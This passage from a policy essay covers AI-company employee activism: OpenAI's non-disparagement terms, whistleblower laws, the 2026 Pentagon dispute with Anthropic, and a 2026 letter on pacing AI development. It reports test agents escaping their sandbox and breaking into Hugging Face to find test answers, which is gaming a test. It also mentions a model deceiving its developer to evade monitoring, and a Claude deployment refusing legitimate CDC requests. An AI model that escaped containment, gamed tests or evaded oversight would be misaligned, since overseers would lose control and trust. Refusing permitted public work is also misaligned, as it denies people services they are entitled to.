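Hasnain quotes a termination letter, reported by Vox, that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims "in order to retain such Units". A non-disparagement clause in the exit agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

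These terms took away one of the main advantages of resigning, the freedom to speak. An OpenAI researcher who left for that reason, as Ruquist had done over Star Wars, could lose several years' pay. Outsiders also could not tell whether former employees stayed silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed a contract.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk. Quartz quoted him as saying he left after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a person can. His refusal was a much costlier signal than any signature on the letter supporting Altman.

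Altman apologised after Vox's first report. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Vox then published documents that made both accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed a termination letter containing the 60-day rule. Business Insider reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and that these papers contained the powers in question. He may have signed without reading the clause, but OpenAI had clearly written the threat into its standard documents.

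OpenAI backed down on 23 May, about a week after the first report. It told former employees that it had never cancelled vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that OpenAI would also drop the non-disparagement clause from its usual exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. This exception meant OpenAI could still bar some people from criticising it, probably those who had negotiated individual settlements. Confidentiality duties also remained.

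OpenAI gave up little by dropping the clause. If it had never taken anyone's equity, as it said, it lost only the ability to threaten to do so. Keeping the clause would have angered current employees, almost all of whom owned equity that the company might one day threaten. The change came about without a petition, through one researcher's refusal, leaked documents and a reporter's persistence.

### The right-to-warn letter

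On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees asked all advanced AI companies to go further, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Seven of the thirteen signers gave their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of the five current OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees to sign openly. The four at OpenAI stayed anonymous even though the company had withdrawn its threat to former staff less than two weeks earlier, which suggests that they did not yet trust OpenAI.

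The signers argued that companies know far more than governments about what their models can do and have financial reasons to keep it to themselves. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can warn the public. Whistleblower laws gave them little cover, because many of the risks that worried the signers were legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

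- The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will let current and former staff raise such concerns publicly or with those same bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

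In May, OpenAI had largely conceded the ban on punishing critics. The last principle was much more demanding, because it would let an employee who thought the company had ignored a warning release its confidential information. The signers tried to limit this by agreeing that staff should use the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed. But they did not say who would decide that it had failed, and a company could fear that a frustrated employee would decide too early.

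OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline partly met the second principle, but the signers had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body. In its published reply, OpenAI did not accept the other demands.

Platformer complained that the signers gave hardly any details. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer also wrote that such letters contained little about what safe development would look like in practice.

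Platformer acknowledged that the signers had a partial excuse, because their agreements prevented them from saying more. OpenAI's promises in May allowed most former staff to criticise the company but not to reveal what they had seen there. Readers therefore had to take the danger on trust, which sceptics had no reason to do. The agreements do not excuse the other omission in the complaint, since the signers could have described good safety practice without revealing any secrets. But because they asked only for procedures, people could support their request whatever they thought of the risks, and legislators could turn it into law fairly easily.

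### California's veto and its 2025 law

Staff first took their concerns to lawmakers during the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them and take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. After OpenAI opposed it, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another signer of the June letter, publicly criticised the company's position. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

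Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of that month, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The decision was his alone, and many of the employees who wrote to him were supporting rules that their own employers opposed. But much of the industry and several members of Congress had asked for a veto, and the employees had no leverage over him.

A year later the legislature passed a narrower bill, SB 53, by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Newsom signed it in September 2025. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes its protections as a response to the concerns of staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. According to a California Assembly analysis, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill and Anthropic supported it. The employees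 were therefore part of a larger coalition, and the June letter probably did more to put whistleblowing on the agenda than to get the bill passed.

The California law protects fewer people than its publicity suggested. As enacted, it defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An engineer who improves a model's coding ability and notices something alarming may have no protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrowing to late amendments.

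A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. The second is a breach of the act itself, such as a materially false statement by the company about catastrophic risk. Critics of the high threshold tend to overlook that employees can report a false statement without showing that 50 lives are in danger.

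In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) points out that the law leaves out contractors, consultants and outside auditors and does not specify whether employees who win can recover back pay. Luskin also argues that whistleblowers would have to show more than a good-faith belief that a danger exists. This is correct, but the test is "reasonable cause to believe", so whistleblowers can be wrong and still be protected. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. That rule should help employees in court, where motives are hard to prove.

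Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These requirements meet part of the letter's second principle. The law does not cover reports to newspapers or the public, so it would not have protected the thirteen signatories for publishing their letter.

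### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would apply to many more people. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) compare the bill with best practice in other industries. They support the bill but describe its gaps in detail and want Congress to strengthen it.

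| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since September 2025 | Not enacted as of August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
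| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | The Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act |
| Telling the public | No protection | No protection |

The federal bill does not require a danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under current federal law, an employee who had warned a government body about this beforehand might have had no protection, because the danger was not clearly illegal. The bill would probably protect that employee if the danger was substantial and specific. In California, the same person would have needed a safety job and either reasonable cause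 to expect a catastrophe or a breach of the state's act to report.

The bill's undefined phrase "appropriately respond" could undermine this advantage. Employees reporting a danger would have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately to it. Gitau and colleagues warn that a company could point to almost any action it had taken, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection. They also found that the bill leaves out many outside researchers who test models before release, because they do not work for the developer.

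The bill's remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, but the bill does not mention equity, which OpenAI had threatened to take. For a researcher with a modest salary and millions of dollars in unvested shares, double back pay could cover only a fraction of the loss. Workers on visas could also still fear losing their right to stay in the country.

The Senate referred the bill to a committee in 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential legislation. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the measure its best chance of a vote. The law firm Steptoe (2026) did not list the measure among the federal AI laws in force on 3 August.

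Congress might also weaken the protection California already gives employees. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override them. Whether employees in California would lose protection would depend on the exceptions to the override and on what a federal law offered instead.

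Dismissals remain hard to contest. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as a warning to other staff, but the public accounts don't show which side is right. A concern about child safety would not count as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, so the act would help in such a case only if the company had also violated it.

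### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The non-profit would have received shares but lost control. Musk was already suing OpenAI over its move away from its non-profit origins.

In April 2025 twelve former employees asked the court in Musk's case to accept a brief opposing the plan. Several of them, including Kokotajlo, had signed the right-to-warn letter. They said that OpenAI had cited the non-profit's control when recruiting people like them, and that removing that control would betray the mission. Unlike outside critics, they could give evidence of what managers had promised them.

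Later that month former employees joined Hinton, legal scholars and others in signing an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. They asked Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to keep the non-profit in control of OpenAI, which had its headquarters in California and was incorporated in Delaware. Attorneys general supervise charities in their states, so both could go to court to stop a charity from giving away its assets or abandoning its purpose.

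On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed the rest of the restructuring to go ahead, on several conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making major changes to these arrangements.

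The campaigners had won their central demand, at least formally, but OpenAI also got much of what it wanted. It replaced its cap on investors' profits with ordinary shares, and the foundation received only about a quarter of them. At first nearly the same people sat on both boards, so they were in effect supervising themselves.

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for keeping the non-profit in control. In December 2024, months before the April letter, Jennings told the court in Musk's case that she was reviewing the plan, and a coalition of Californian charities had been pressing Bonta since the winter. OpenAI's investors wanted the restructuring, and it could not safely proceed while either official might sue. The former employees probably strengthened the officials' case by showing that the non-profit's control had been a real promise that people had based their careers on.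 Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the terms would have been weaker without the former employees' involvement.

The court never ruled on that promise. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its obligations (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The former employees had made much the same argument to a court and to two attorneys general, and it helped only where the officials could act on their own authority.

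Newsom's veto shows that an official with the power to decide may refuse. The attorneys general, unlike him, already had a legal duty to protect the charity, so the campaigners could ask them to enforce existing law instead of making a new one. This also limited what the campaigners could ask for. Bonta and Jennings could insist that OpenAI honour its charitable purpose, but they had no general authority to make it train models more slowly, and their duty to protect charities gave them no power over Google or other ordinary companies.

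A public letter can raise any issue and address every company at once, as the letter from thirteen signatories did in June 2024, but the companies can ignore it. Only part of that letter's request became law, fifteen months later and after work by many other people. Promises that a company makes under public pressure are also easier to withdraw than legally binding ones. Google removed its commitment on weapons in 2025 by editing a web page, whereas OpenAI would have to notify two attorneys general before removing its foundation's control.

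## Protests over Pentagon contracts in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration blacklisted the company. The refusal came from Anthropic's managers, whereas in 2018 Google's employees had objected to a Pentagon contract that their managers wanted to keep. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse the same uses. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting and promised to change parts of it after a backlash. Google signed a deal that spring over its employees' objections.

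### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon granted the company a top-secret clearance while those limits were in force.

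In autumn 2025 Anthropic and defense officials began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The officials asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with "any lawful purpose" terms, which let a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such terms in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two.

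Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Legal experts told Fortune's Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy people's data from commercial brokers, and that an AI system could combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this. Amodei also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to use in weapons, and that a mistake could be grave.

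Anthropic's position was much narrower than that of the Google petitioners, who had wanted their company out of "the business of war" altogether. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, and it had made a pitch in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest. It could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two limits, so the argument was over what the Pentagon would promise.

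Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

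At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

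Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". By that estimate, the company had risked at least ten times the value of its Pentagon agreement, which made its refusal one of the most costly signals in the history of AI protest. However, Amodei could not have known the full cost when he first refused.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

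The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and government lawyers argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. They also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models.

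Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Lin took this as further evidence that nobody at the Pentagon really suspected sabotage. The government's interest in Anthropic's next model, Mythos, suggests the same. In May, officials were working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats while government lawyers were defending the blacklisting in court, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

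The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion about the second statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation made under that statute, saying it would not lightly interfere with the military's choice of technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, and that it rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

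The two courts therefore disagree about the government's motives as well as about the law. In practice, Anthropic is excluded from Pentagon contracts but can work for other agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude outside their Pentagon work. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported this in April after the first two rulings, and later rulings changed little.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggested that the law was aimed at other threats. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels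 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

A final win for Anthropic would protect companies that state their limits publicly. It would do little directly for their employees. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so Google could still dismiss an engineer for saying what Amodei said.

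### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI in February, and employees of both companies published a joint open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, before Hegseth's deadline expired. They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight".

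The open letter initially had nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. The total soon passed 450, including almost 400 from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It was close to 900 by 10 March and later reached nearly a thousand. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini, Google's main family of models.

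The organisers thought the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that its rival would accept the terms first. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Reece 2026). They saw this as a problem of common knowledge, which the letter's list of names could help solve.

However, the list only showed engineers at Google and OpenAI what some of their counterparts thought, and the engineers were not negotiating. Google's executives needed to know what OpenAI's executives would do, and a few dozen signatures from OpenAI's staff were little evidence of that. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, but it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. A company that supports a rival's position is not bound to act on it, and can gain business when the rival refuses. The letter might have worked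 better if the signers had asked both chief executives to promise publicly to refuse as long as the other did.

Within hours of Anthropic filing its lawsuits, more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness and discourage the people who best understand the technology from discussing its dangers. Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, was backing a competitor against a government his employer was negotiating with. That carried more risk than signing a petition, especially for someone so senior.

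Lin, who counted 38 signers, cited the brief twice as evidence that the blacklisting would discourage open debate. This helped Anthropic establish one of the three elements of its First Amendment claim, but the government had not contested that element, so the brief probably did not change the result. Employees of the two companies also filed in the D.C. Circuit, alongside former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians, but Anthropic lost there.

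### OpenAI's deal and the backlash

OpenAI had agreed to let the government put its models to "all lawful use", apparently the same wording Anthropic had turned down. Amodei told his staff in a memo, which soon leaked, that the protections OpenAI said it had obtained were "safety theater". He called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies".

The deal divided OpenAI's employees. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was partly about haste, and OpenAI had indeed signed quickly.

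Meanwhile, customers began boycotting ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

The terms seem to have changed, but only to a limited extent. The original deal let the government do whatever was lawful. By May, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the contract seemed to contain "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. If so, it would forbid some things that the law permits, as Anthropic's limit on surveillance was meant to do. But Bullock warned that OpenAI had published only a small portion of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. The employees had asked the company to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and it had accepted them with amendments.

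Employees probably did not win those amendments alone. Only about 50 or 60 of the first 450 signatures on the joint letter came from OpenAI, whereas nearly all of its staff had threatened to leave in 2023 to get Altman back. One senior resignation embarrassed the company but did not threaten its operations. The boycott was different because OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the public, and its customers could easily switch to a competitor such as Claude. In the employer's inequality, staff dissent added little to the cost of replacing people (n × q × r), but customers made the damage to reputation (b) visible almost at once. Altman apologized after both kinds of pressure, and no public evidence separates their effects.

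### Google's deal

Google's employees had longer to organise. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this". When news of a likely agreement leaked, close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing it. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that around a thousand had signed by early May.

Google signed regardless, agreeing that the military could use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces and would continue to.

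The agreement mentions the two uses that Anthropic refused. It says that Google's technology "is not intended for" mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, and that the Pentagon should not use it in those ways. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

Lawyers considered Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's in two respects. Bullock found no guarantee on surveillance like the one OpenAI seemed to have obtained. He also concluded that Google has to remove any safety feature in Gemini that stops the government from doing something lawful, a duty that did not appear in the published parts of OpenAI's contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

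The duty to remove safeguards may matter more in the long run than the missing guarantee. A safety-trained model might refuse to compile a file on every member of a protest movement, and that refusal would work even if nobody outside the classified network knew of the request. Under Bullock's reading, officials could have Google switch off the refusal as long as the request was legal.

Google's weaker terms also drew less protest. The DeepMind researcher said that after the anger at OpenAI, Google seemed to hope that "people have moved on and this is the new normal". OpenAI faced a boycott and got some apparent protection against surveillance, while Google faced mainly a letter and got less. Two companies are too few to prove that the boycott made the difference, and their contracts may have differed for other reasons, but this is what one would expect if customers had more influence than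 staff.

### The case for "any lawful purpose"

Hegseth's main argument, which he made in announcing the designation, was that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, Congress can ban a use of AI, and courts can punish officials who break the law, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote on its terms of service. If every supplier wrote its own exceptions, commanders would have to follow a different set of private rules for each product. If Amodei can block surveillance, then by the same principle a less scrupulous executive could block the defence of an ally.

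The Pentagon also had practical concerns. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under missile attack would not have time for that call. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Government lawyers pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but the incident shows that a model's built-in safeguards can obstruct legitimate public work.

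Altman also made a version of the democratic argument, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Google could add that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, and that refusing them carried serious legal and business risks. Anthropic's experience had shown that those risks were real. The anonymous DeepMind researcher conceded that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone, but feared that the contracts would set a precedent for more capable systems and be very hard to tighten later.

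These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose its suppliers. They are much weaker reasons to forbid a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business. A supplier that declines a job doesn't control military decisions unless no one else can do the work, and Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

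The democratic argument also assumes that elected representatives have considered the question. Congress has not decided whether agencies may use AI to analyze data bought from brokers, and the practice is lawful because older statutes did not anticipate it. Voters also cannot judge how the military uses a model on a classified network. Employees who press for contractual limits are asking for a temporary substitute for a law, so critics can reply that they should ask Congress for the law instead.

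### Google in 2018 and 2026

Google's managers gave in to employees over Maven in 2018 after three months of protest. They did not give in to the 2026 protests, by which time almost everything that had helped the employees in 2018 had changed.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 4,000, about 6% of the workforce | Close to 600, later around 1,000 |
| Rival suppliers | More than a dozen defence firms offered to replace Google after it withdrew | At least five large technology companies had accepted similar terms |
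| Government's response to a refusal | Officials criticised Google but still allowed it to seek other contracts | The government blacklisted Anthropic |
| Internal communication | Staff used mailing lists, and managers held debates | Google had closed many lists and did not clearly announce the deal |
| Job market | Employers were short of AI specialists | Layoffs and automation had made jobs less secure |
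| Leaders' view of military work | The head of Google Cloud regretted signing before the company had ethical guidelines | Google had dropped its promise on weapons and "proudly" worked with the military |

The fall in signatures is larger as a share of the workforce than in absolute numbers. A thousand people would have been only 1.4% of the 70,000 who worked for Google's parent company in 2018, and the company has grown a great deal since. Some of the decline must have happened because it had become so hard to reach colleagues, so the count probably understates how many employees would have objected if they had known about the deal. However, managers deciding whether to sign it respond to the objections they can see.

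In 2018, a small group of Google employees with rare skills had held up the company's secret government work by refusing to build the air gap, so the number of protesters alone does not explain the outcome in 2026. DeepMind's researchers were in a weaker position because they had already built Gemini, a general-purpose model that Google could supply to the Pentagon without asking them to start a separate weapons project. To withhold their labour effectively, they would have had to stop improving Google's main AI product.

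Government retaliation did most to change the financial calculation. On the same assumptions as the Maven example, a fifth of revenue is profit and each departure costs the company $400,000. A $200 million contract, the ceiling of Anthropic's agreement, would then bring in $40 million in profit, which 100 departures would cancel out. If refusing the contract also cost the company $2 billion in other revenue, a low reading of Anthropic's estimate, the profit at stake would rise to $440 million and the break-even point to 1,100 departures, more than the number of people who signed the Google letter. Google's figures would be different, and the example leaves out damage to hiring and reputation, but a threat of this kind can outweigh almost any petition.

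The threat cannot be the whole explanation, because Google had removed its promise on weapons a year before the government punished anyone for refusing. Its leaders already wanted more defence work. But they had withdrawn from the drone-swarm contest only about two weeks before the blacklisting, so they apparently still observed some limits then. Most plausibly, Google's managers wanted a Pentagon deal anyway, and the government's treatment of Anthropic weakened the case for insisting on stricter terms.

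Other technology companies have reason to fear the same treatment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, called the September ruling "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that it increased uncertainty for contractors. Congress could remove much of the threat. By late July, a draft of the next defence bill would have barred the government from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to a courtroom report, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Under such a rule, a company that turned the Pentagon down would risk little more than the contract, as Google had in 2018, and its employees would need far fewer resignations to change its mind.

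## The July 2026 statement on pacing AI development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help prepare ways to limit the speed of AI development across companies, in case they are ever needed. The signers worked for the companies that build the most capable models, while most of the people who called for a pause in 2023 were not developing AI themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

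### The June report and the July break-in

Anthropic had raised the idea on 4 June in *When AI Builds Itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work, Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

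On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards to test their hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the agents exploited an unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

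The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman described a security breach as the first he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

The employees' letter appeared a week later. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), from the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, described the break-in as almost certainly the main catalyst. The break-in probably explains why so many people signed so quickly. But the signers do not mention it, and their argument closely follows Anthropic's June report, so a similar letter might have appeared without the break-in.

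### What the signers asked for

The signers say that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is "not guaranteed". They report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Several signers run research at those companies, so they were in a good position to know. They see "a real risk" that AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it, but they do not estimate the risk or describe what would happen.

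The signers also say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". The wording is doubly cautious, since they ask only for an option and say only that it may be needed. They argue that no company or country will slow down alone, because each is under "intense competitive pressure", and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

In one sentence, the statement asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Support could mean anything from funding to public endorsement. The signers do not say which countries should take part, and they do not ask anyone to use the tools once they exist. The request covers only automated development, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. This would be hard to separate from other development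 at a company where Claude already writes most of the code.

The signers give no examples of the tools. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that other people can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if its developer reports enough information about them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of the work a company says its chips are doing and check that the results match.

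Governance tools would have to settle who may order a slowdown and when, but the July signers did not specify what should trigger one. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, suggested linking pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

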